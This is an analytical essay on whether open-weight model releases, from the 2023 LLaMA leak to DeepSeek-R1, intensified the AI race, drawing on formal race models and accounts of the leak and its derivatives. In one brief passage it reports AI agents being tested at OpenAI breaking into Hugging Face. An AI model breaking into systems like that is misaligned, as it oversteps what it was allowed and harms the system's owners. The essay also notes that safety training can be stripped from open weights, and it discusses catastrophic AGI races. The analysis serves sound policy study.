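# Open-weight AI releases from LLaMA to DeepSeek-R1: did they intensify the AI race, and are the releasers to blame?

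## Model weights, open releases and the charge against the releasers

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone may download. Three events between 2023 and 2025 made strong open-weight models publicly available. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA, a language model Meta had meant for approved researchers, on an internet forum. From July 2023 Meta deliberately gave away the weights of LLaMA's successors. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published R1, which came close to the best American systems on several tests. After each event people talked of closer competition and shorter schedules, and some critics concluded that whoever had published the weights had made the race to build advanced AI more dangerous. That charge includes a factual claim about what the releases did and a moral claim about who is to blame, which need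 different kinds of argument.

### What a downloader gets

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the words so far. Each prediction is the result of a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in it that stay the same from one question to the next. They start out random. During training, the program makes predictions about existing text, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to the company's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023).

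Training a large model is expensive, but anyone who copies the finished weights gets the result for the price of storing them. Meta used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to its *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024). The largest LLaMA, an earlier and smaller model, takes up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a portable drive.

The developer of a closed model keeps the file on servers that it controls. Customers type into an app, or connect their own software to a paid interface, and get text back. Some developers also sell limited customisation, which they supervise. So the developer can monitor requests, refuse some, suspend an account, and repair or retire the model for everyone at once.

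None of this binds a downloader. Meta wrote that developers who download Llama can customise it fully, train it on new data and run it on their own premises, all without sharing any data with Meta. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that some research on how models work inside also requires direct access to the weights. The paper, whose co-authors include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, also says that a malicious user can remove a model's safety training and pass on the altered copy, and that the original developer has no way of knowing.

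The same freedom can also help defenders. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face asked leading closed models to help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used GLM, an open-weight model without those restrictions, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a guide by the industry analyst firm RedMonk.

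Being allowed to download a model doesn't give someone the means to run it. Meta conceded that the 405B model is a challenge for the average developer to use, and the company had to store each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 to fit the model into a single server. Open-weight models have since grown much larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights). Tse and colleagues infer that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a danger from actors with money and expertise. Rival AI developers also have both, which matters more for the question of racing.

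Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models "come with no undo button". A hosting site can delete its download page, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep their copies and post them again. A fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues call this an asymmetry, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. A developer that releases a model therefore makes an irreversible decision based on what it knows at the time, while one that waits keeps both options.

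### Fine-tuning, distillation and reasoning models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a fairly small set of examples and at a small fraction of the original cost. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA to make a chatbot, Alpaca. They took it down soon after release because it gave wrong and troubling answers, as Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley recounted in a US Senate (2023) letter to Meta.

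Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a second one, often smaller and cheaper to run, on the answers. Google makes its open-weight Gemma models from its closed Gemini models this way, according to RedMonk. Few people object when a company distils its own model, but distilling a competitor's model can break the competitor's terms of service. American accusations of this kind against Chinese developers had escalated by 2026, though RedMonk's guide describes them as unsubstantiated. With Llama 3.1, Meta changed its licence to let developers use the model's outputs to improve other models.

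A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. The most important example here is DeepSeek-R1. Given a mathematics problem, it writes out long working, in which it may abandon one approach and try another, before it states a result. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a closed reasoning model, in September 2024.

### Open weights and open source

Meta's Llama models are not open source by the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source software, although Meta and many journalists have called them that. The initiative's definition of open source AI requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also be free to use the system for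 any purpose. Almost no prominent developer meets all these requirements. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the required information about the data. Mozilla's chief technology officer mentions an exception outside that group, a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together.

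Someone with only the weights can run and modify a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or reliably find out what went into it. Licences restrict some releases further, at least on paper. The first LLaMA licence ruled out commercial use. Later licences forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes. They conclude that access to the weights is a more urgent issue for governance than the legal terms. This seems right for competition too, since the weights are the product of the most expensive step in building a model.

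### From LLaMA to late 2026

Developers were releasing model weights before the practice became controversial. In 2012 researchers released the weights of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, and in 2018 OpenAI did the same with its first language model, GPT-1. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, and in 2020 it withheld the weights of GPT-3. Björkegren (2026) records two explanations for the change in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. OpenAI said it feared harm, such as influence campaigns that could destabilise politics. Other observers noted that OpenAI became secretive just as the models became commercially valuable. Much of the industry had closed its models by the time Meta announced LLaMA.

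- On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes and offered the weights to researchers and officials, who had to apply and whom Meta approved case by case.
- On 3 March 2023 someone uploaded the weights to the forum 4chan as a torrent, a way of sharing files in which users copy them from one another, as reported in Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.
- On 18 July 2023 Meta (2023) released Llama 2, weights included, free of charge for research and commercial use.
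- On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version ranked second among the 67 models then on the list behind Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress.
- In December 2024, around Christmas, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3.
- On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it had built on V3 and that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.
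- In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, stood at a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a common index. The largest Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind on its release, counting from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, counting from the preview of o1. DeepSeek-R1 caused more alarm even though it was further from the frontier on this index. The lag also differed by country in late 2026, when the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, roughly three months more than China's Kimi.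 These figures leave out models that companies had built but not yet released, so open-weight models may be further behind the best model inside a laboratory.

### The argument for blame

The early complaints about open weights were mainly about misuse rather than racing. On 6 June 2023, US senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about fraud, malware and harassment. They called the spread of LLaMA regrettable but predictable, and wrote that Meta "should have known" it would happen. They asked what risk assessments the company had carried out, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through its own interface instead. On competition, the senators if anything favoured openness. They warned in the same letter that concentrating AI expertise in a few firms could stifle innovation, and granted that open models could help keep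 those firms from dominating the field. Tse and colleagues also count stronger competition among the benefits of open weights.

The charge that concerns racing turns this benefit into the harm. More developers near the front, or developers closer together, may give each of them a reason to hurry, and a developer in a hurry may cut back on safety. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The releases tightened competition among AI developers or quickened its pace.
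2. This did harm, for instance by cutting the time for safety work.
3. The releasers contributed causally to that harm.
4. They could have foreseen it.
5. They had no sufficient justification for what they did.
6. So they are blameworthy.

The first premise contains two separate claims, one about competition and one about pace. The frontier is the most capable set of models publicly available at a given time, and the front-runner's lead is how far it is ahead of the next developer, measured in time or capability. Competition tightens when the lead shrinks or when more developers come near the frontier. The pace is how fast the frontier advances. Either can change without the other. Competition can tighten because five companies come close to a leader that has slowed down, and the pace can increase while a single leader has no close rivals. People who speak of "compressed timelines" often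 blur this distinction, because the phrase can mean less time between rival releases, less time for testing before a release, or less time before advanced AI arrives.

The later premises depend on distinguishing three kinds of responsibility. A person or company is causally responsible for an outcome if their actions helped produce it, even if it would have happened anyway. They are blameworthy if they acted wrongly and have no adequate excuse. They are legally liable if the law allows a court or regulator to make them pay or otherwise answer for what happened. If a driver skids on ice that nobody could have seen and crashes, the driver caused the crash but is not to blame for it, and whether the driver's insurer has to pay is a separate question.

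The argument for blame moves from the first notion to the second and does not cover the third. Premise 3 supplies the causal responsibility. Premises 4 and 5 are meant to rule out the two usual replies. One is that the releaser could not have known, which is an excuse. The other is that the releaser had good enough reason to go ahead, which is a justification and means the act was not wrong. The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true of the same party. This requirement matters in the case of March 2023, where one party distributed the weights under conditions and another posted them on 4chan, because the two may have had very different ideas of what would follow.

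## How an open release can tighten a race

People who say an open release intensified the AI race may mean that more developers are competing, that the leader's lead has shrunk, that the frontier is moving faster, or that developers are taking less care. The first three fall under premise 1 of the argument for blame. Loss of care falls under premise 2, because it is one of the harms a tighter race might cause.

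The pace can quicken without closer competition, and each of the other changes can also happen on its own. If ten new companies reach second place while the leader stays two years ahead, there are more competitors, but the leader has no new reason to hurry. If a sole rival copies published methods and cuts a two-year gap to two months, the lead has shrunk, but nobody has joined the race and the frontier is moving no faster. And a company can save money by dropping a safety test that ran alongside its other work, which makes it less careful but doesn't speed up its release.

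A race can even become safer as it speeds up. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Giving every firm more resources always brought AGI sooner. When there were few firms, it could also make the outcome safer, because each firm had enough to put into both, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Adding firms raised the risk, because each then put a larger share of its resources into speed. A release that brings in new competitors might therefore have the opposite effect on safety from one that only saves existing competitors some work.

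### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a small model that later writers have extended and disputed. In it, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

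A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. When µ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution gains only one point, while ability can be worth up to ten. When µ is 0.1, the least able team can beat the most able by skipping precautions that the other takes.

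Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
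- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to work. The expected loss is ε/n.

No team wants to change its choice when gain and loss are equal, which happens at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) if µ is below en. If µ is above en, every team chooses complete safety.

Suppose instead that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while staying second is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The leader can raise its safety until these two values are equal, so it chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If its lead shrinks to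 0.1, the risk is 90%.

The probability of disaster with public information, averaged over all the leads that chance might produce, is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. A longer formula covers larger values of µ. The table gives results for µ = 0.6.

| Probability of disaster, µ = 0.6 | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No information, e = 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Public information, e = 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
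| No information, e = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Public information, e = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Going from two teams to five makes things worse in every row, and so does knowledge. But with public information, extra teams do harm only by making the best two likely to be closer together. The average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), which is 0.2 for two teams and 0.1 for five. A sixth team that everybody knew to be hopeless would not change the leader's choice.

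More teams can also lower the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' third case, each team knows only its own capability, so weak teams take more risks and strong ones are careful. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and about 1.3% for five. The risk falls because a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When µ is small, extra teams raise the risk in this case too.

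### What a release changes in the model

In the race model with public information, the leader's level of safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and whether a release shortens that lead depends on who publishes. If the leader publishes its best weights, everyone who can run them has a model as good as the leader's. If the runner-up publishes, the developers behind it can catch up to it, but the gap between first and second doesn't immediately change, so the leader has no reason to change its level of safety.

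DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index. A release from behind the frontier can still tighten a race later, either because a developer it helps overtakes the runner-up or because the leader learns from it that the others are closer than it had thought.

An open release adds teams to the race only if it helps new organisations that could build a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and lists as a benefit of open weights that organisations without that much money can build on existing systems. Most of them will adapt a model to a language or a profession and have no prospect of building the next frontier model, so they don't increase the number of teams. The most likely new teams are companies that already have chips, money and researchers but lack a good model to start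 from.

Those companies may also gain less from a release than poorer ones do. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) calculated how much a release adds to what someone would otherwise have. If a person or company finds substitutes at a steady rate of λ a year, a release adds a fraction e^(−λt) of the model's usefulness to what they could expect to have after t years. After one year, that fraction is 37% for a company that would need one year on average to get something equivalent, and 78% for one that would need four. Commey was comparing attackers with defenders, but the calculation applies equally well to rivals, so a release tends to help most those who are least able to race.

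Rivals can also test a released model without limits and see its size and structure. They could already measure how good a closed model is by paying to use it, so from a release they mostly learn how the model works and what it costs to run. In the table, when e is 1, the risk for two teams rises from 0.70 under complete ignorance to 0.80 under complete knowledge. A single release would produce only part of that change.

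The effect of an open release on enmity is less clear. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims as ways to reduce enmity. A developer that expects to get a rival's model for free has less to lose if the rival wins. But a release can also frighten people, for instance by showing a government that companies in a hostile country are closer than it believed.

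Finally, if developers start from the same published model, their capabilities may bunch together, which corresponds to a lower µ in the race model. Cutting corners is then more likely to decide which team wins, so the risk rises. With two teams and e = 1, halving µ to 0.3 raises the risk from 0.70 to 0.85 without information and from 0.80 to 0.90 with it.

### Bostrom on openness

This levelling is the core of Bostrom's argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), published seven years before the LLaMA leak. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them can then build systems near the state of the art, so the last stage of the race is more closely contested.

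Bostrom illustrated the effect on small developers with a simple calculation, in which building an AI takes several key ideas and researchers have ideas at random. If a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea in some period, a group of ten has a 63% chance, about 6.6 times as high. When all the ideas but one are public, the group is therefore 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. When each has to find three ideas independently, the group is about 290 times as likely to succeed (6.6 cubed). Secrecy thus favours large groups, and openness reduces their advantage because a small group needs to find only the last idea.

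In Bostrom's account, a leader with close rivals loses the option to pause. Some safety work may be possible only once the AI itself is nearly finished, and Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six more months to design, build and test. A developer with a two-year lead can spend those months and still be first, but one with a three-month lead would give up first place, perhaps to someone less careful. If many developers are close behind, there is a good chance that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten.

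The other option developers lose is using safety measures that make an AI perform worse. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer far in front might accept that until it found a better method or reached an agreement with its competitors, but a developer in a close race might lose its place by doing so.

Both arguments concern the size of the lead and the number of rivals. Bostrom expected a marginal increase in openness to have at most a modest effect on the pace of AI development. He also thought openness would make it less likely that a small group would keep the benefits of AI to itself, and he favoured openness about safety methods. Critics who think open-weight releases brought advanced AI much closer need another argument for that claim.

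Bostrom used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas, continuously and as soon as practical. Someone who publishes weights may do none of this. Code and methods would let a rival that can pay for the computing build its own models, but weights alone give it one finished model that it can't rebuild.

Bostrom expected computing power to go on separating developers under openness, but anyone who downloads a model's weights avoids the computation needed to train that model. Open weights therefore narrow the gap between developers more than the openness he described, though the effect is less lasting. Released weights stay the same while the frontier advances, so the gap widens again unless somebody keeps releasing better ones.

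This weakens the argument about pausing. A leader that stops for six months loses its place only to a developer that can train something better, and a copy of an older model doesn't by itself give anyone that ability. The copy may help a rival that can fine-tune it, use it to produce training examples, or learn from an accompanying paper how it was trained. The argument applies best when a release includes a full account of the training method and reaches developers that already have the chips to use it.

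Bostrom argued that AIs built from the same template might all contain the same flaw, which could undermine some people's hope that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. This worry applies more strongly to open weights, because models fine-tuned from a single published file share far more than a template.

### How free models might slow a race

Free models take revenue from companies that sell models, and those companies fund much of frontier research. The economist Joseph Schumpeter is the usual source for the idea that firms invest in new products because they hope for a period of monopoly profit. If everyone can copy a new idea immediately, its inventor can't earn back the cost and may not pay for the next one. Bostrom concluded from this that a general rule requiring openness might slow AI development.

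When one developer voluntarily gives its work away, the others can still keep their secrets. Even so, Bostrom cites an economic growth model by Gilles Saint-Paul (2003) in which, for some parameter values, philanthropic innovation drives out so much commercial innovation that growth falls. Bostrom still thought that a philanthropist would probably speed up progress by publishing, at least if the work was theoretical or improved methods rather than a direct competitor to commercial products. Finished weights are much closer to a competing product than to theoretical work, so Saint-Paul's effect is more plausible for open weights than for the open science that Bostrom mostly had in mind.

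Firms would still have reasons to do research. They would want the skill to use other people's ideas and the head start an inventor has before others catch up. They might also sell something that becomes more valuable when the model is free, and they need to attract researchers who want to publish. Mladenovic and colleagues (2026) have modelled the separate question of why a trailing firm would choose to release.

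An open release can also reduce a company's revenue without weakening its incentive to improve. *how do open ai models affect incentive to race*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a developer whose revenue is proportional to the difference in quality between its own model and the best free one. If its model scores 10 and the free one scores 6, it can charge for 4 points of difference. A new release that raises the free model to 8 halves its revenue, but improving from 10 to 11 still lets it charge for one more point, as it did before. On these assumptions, the company has the same incentive to race until it can no longer cover its costs and gives up.

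A commenter on the post imagined a company that wants to make a profit but would rather not push the frontier as fast as it can. As long as its current models are profitable, it can hold back. Once a free model makes them unprofitable, the company works as hard as it can to build something better. This seems the most plausible way for a free model to speed up the race, but it works only if the company had been holding back.

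The size of the prize also affects how fast laboratories race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that decide how much of their computing power to put into research. The first to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them. A laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes enough danger to clear a hurdle, so a higher hurdle makes the laboratories race faster. The hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from a month's head start, and π the prize's share of what the whole industry stands to gain.

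Gan's baseline has three laboratories and a hurdle of 8.3% a month. The last stage of development takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With two laboratories, that stage takes 27.7 months and the chance falls to 53%, while with four it takes 14.6 months and the chance rises to 81%. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at any given research effort stays the same however many laboratories share it. If an early finish counts for half as much, three laboratories take 29.4 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. Halving the prize's share has the same effect, because κ and π enter the hurdle only as a product.

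A release might both add a competitor and shrink the prize. If a fourth laboratory joins and the prize falls to a third of its original size, Gan's formula gives a hurdle of about 5.5%, well below the original 8.3%, and the four would race more slowly than the three did. If the prize stays the same, the hurdle rises to 10.6%. Whether the prize shrinks depends on what the laboratories are racing for. Free models make the prize smaller for a company that wants to sell today's models, but a company seeking the value of a future AGI may not expect AGI to be released for free.

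Gan also considered an extreme form of open source, in which every laboratory publishes every finding immediately. The laboratories then slow to the pace they would have chosen together, taking 69 months instead of 18, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. They have no reason to race because none can get ahead. Each also takes the full danger of its research into account, because that research moves every laboratory forward.

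Gan's conclusion can be reconciled with Bostrom's, that closer rivals mean more danger, because developers in Bostrom's model can still pull ahead of one another, while those in Gan's can't. On that reading, a little openness may be worse than none, and complete openness better than either. Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal. They come late, which gives the publisher a head start; laboratories keep some research to themselves; and foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, can read what is published. The first two apply to open-weight releases almost by definition, since a developer publishes a finished model and goes on working privately on the next.

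Computing power limits all of these effects. Meta used 16,000 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, and releasing the weights doesn't give other developers that hardware. As Bostrom pointed out, if good models and methods are free, the main advantage left is hardware. The developers with the most of it may stay in front however many others have the weights.

### What rivals can see

In the 2013 model, a race is more dangerous when teams know everyone's capabilities than when they are completely ignorant, so a release might do harm just by revealing how close the others are. That model assumes that a team with even a slight lead is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), luck also affects who wins, and the effect of revealing capabilities depends on how decisive a small lead is. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities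 may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. The danger from close rivals matters more if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. When luck matters more, the race tends to be safer if all teams can see each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

Information is even more useful if developers can respond to it. In Armstrong's model, each team makes one choice and cannot change it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research improves at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Both firms race if the danger is slight, but if it is great, a leader does best to stop at a certain distance and wait, even while the follower catches up. At intermediate levels of danger,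 either pattern can last, because each firm's fear of setting off a race can keep both slow.

This challenges the claim that a close race rules out pausing. In this model, a follower that catches up creates no new danger, and a release that helped it do so would be harmless in itself. Bostrom would presumably answer that two sensible firms are an easy case. Fudenberg and Koh addressed a version of that objection in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models two firms that can stop but not restart. If each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both continue until disaster strikes. They modelled only two firms, but each additional developer near the front gives the others one more firm to trust.

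In both papers, restraint depends on firms seeing what their rivals are doing in time to react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can race secretly until the other finds out. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and each firm's new models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of work at full speed. Published weights don't help much with this, because they show what a developer has chosen to release, not what it has developed internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators with access to internal work. In *Racing to Ruin*, they add that faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm is then tempted to let the other stop first.

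Studies also differ on what a trailing developer does when it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links riskier choices to being behind, which suggests that a release could lead trailing developers to take fewer risks by bringing them closer to the leader. But the finding came from exploratory analysis, and the experiment varied only the players' private risk, not how much competition they faced. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. When the rivalry is moderate or the trailing state is not very capable, that state holds off unless it catches up with the leader. A release that helped it catch up could therefore prompt it to go ahead.

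### One winner and one finish

In the 2013 model, teams race only once. One team wins, its AI either works or causes a disaster, and nothing the losers do afterwards matters. Since 2023, however, AI companies have released new models every few months, customers can switch, and a company that is behind in spring may be ahead by autumn. A company that loses its lead loses money but may still recover, so the pressure to drop precautions for any one release should be weaker than in the model, though it returns with every release.

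In Gan's contest, a lead improves a laboratory's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A laboratory that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55%, compared with 33% if all three finish together. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether some future system will give its owner a lasting advantage. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first true AI would. If they were right, the chatbot rivalry of 2023 and 2025 matters mainly for the position it left each company in before the decisive part of the race.

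A company that loses the race may still deploy a dangerous system, and the weights of a model that never led the field can cause harm if misused. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore made overall safety depend on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. The more the loser's precautions mattered, the more dangerous the race became, partly because trailing teams took fewer precautions and partly because each side relied on the other to be careful.

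The probabilities also aren't forecasts. The 0.70 and 0.88 in the worked example follow from setting µ to 0.6, and nobody knows how to measure µ in a real company. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would put half their computing power into research. The calculation can show how a fourth laboratory or a smaller prize would change the result, but it isn't evidence that any real laboratory is racing.

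## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta tried to control who got LLaMA's weights, but it gave approved applicants a link to download complete copies. It released them under a non-commercial licence, chosen "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The weights leaked about a week later.

### How the weights got out

A 4chan user called llamanon posted a torrent of the smallest and largest LLaMA models to the site's technology board, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone also filed a pull request on Meta's GitHub page asking the company to add the torrent link.

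Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, described what happened next in an interview with The Verge on 6 March. Presser had started the torrent, a download expected to take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. The link downloaded the models directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. Presser told everyone about it, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying all four models, about 235 gigabytes, to a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads, and set a public script to download them from there.

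Presser thought that the leaker was an approved applicant rather than a Meta employee and that Meta could identify the person by matching the link against its records.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company still thought its strategy balanced responsibility and openness, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*). Meanwhile, it sent takedown requests, including a copyright notice to GitHub on 20 March against Presser's script (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, nearly all copies of the original.

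### What LLaMA could do

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Two-thirds of the training text came from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest included Wikipedia, books, computer code and scientific papers. The 13-billion-weight model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA 46.9% and the largest LLaMA 63.4%.

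GPT-3 dated from 2020, though, and closed models had since improved. Google's PaLM scored 69.3% on the same test and a newer OpenAI model scored 77.4%, so the leaked model was good but not at the frontier.

LLaMA was unusually capable for its size. Earlier researchers, studying how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, had recommended training a model with 10 billion weights on about 200 billion tokens. Touvron and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion weights was still improving after a trillion tokens. Training a small model for that long uses the training budget inefficiently, but it makes the model cheaper to run than a larger one of similar ability. Meta used about a million chip-hours to train the largest LLaMA, while the version with 13 billion weights ran on a single chip. People could already download larger models, such as BLOOM, which was about the size of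 GPT-3. These were harder to run, and Touvron and colleagues judged that none could compete with the better closed models.

Users soon reduced LLaMA's memory requirements further by rounding its weights, a technique called quantisation. The version with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Rounding each weight to one of 16 values reduces this to half a byte per weight, or about 6.5 gigabytes in total, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. The rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate.

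### What people built from it

On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. The developer Simon Willison recorded in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that within days someone had the model producing a token a second on an old Pixel 5 phone. He called it a "Stable Diffusion moment", after an image generator that had set off a similar burst of tinkering once people could run it themselves.

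LLaMA could continue a text but was bad at following instructions. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) set out to fix that on an academic budget. Starting from 175 examples written by people, they had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these for three hours, for less than $100. Five of the researchers, all students, compared the result with text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

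The Stanford team that built Alpaca seems to have had legitimate access to LLaMA, although Alpaca is often listed among the consequences of the leak. Taori and colleagues thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA and asked the company for guidance before publishing their own weights. Some of the misuse may not have resulted from the leak either. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users prompted one LLaMA chatbot to produce hate speech, but its maker said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

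Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, cut the cost of fine-tuning further with Alpaca-LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in the large tables of weights that make up much of a language model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the tables alone and learns a correction to each one, built by multiplying two thin tables together. A full correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a size used in the smallest LLaMA, has about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 have only 65,536. One consumer graphics card could do the training within hours. The finished model could run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card that sold for $55, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

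At the end of March, a team from several universities made Vicuna by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Training cost about $300. The team used GPT-4 to grade both models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023).

### Why they looked closer to ChatGPT than they were

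The Vicuna team called its own test "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not good at marking mathematics or code. GPT-4 also marked leniently. It gave the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 74% of Vicuna's total, though that model often fails to follow instructions at all. Vicuna could therefore score 92% of ChatGPT's total and still be much less capable.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on varying amounts of ChatGPT output, much of it from the site that the Vicuna team had used. About 70 paid raters compared answers to 255 prompts and judged roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the models did no better than before the imitation training,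 and sometimes did worse.

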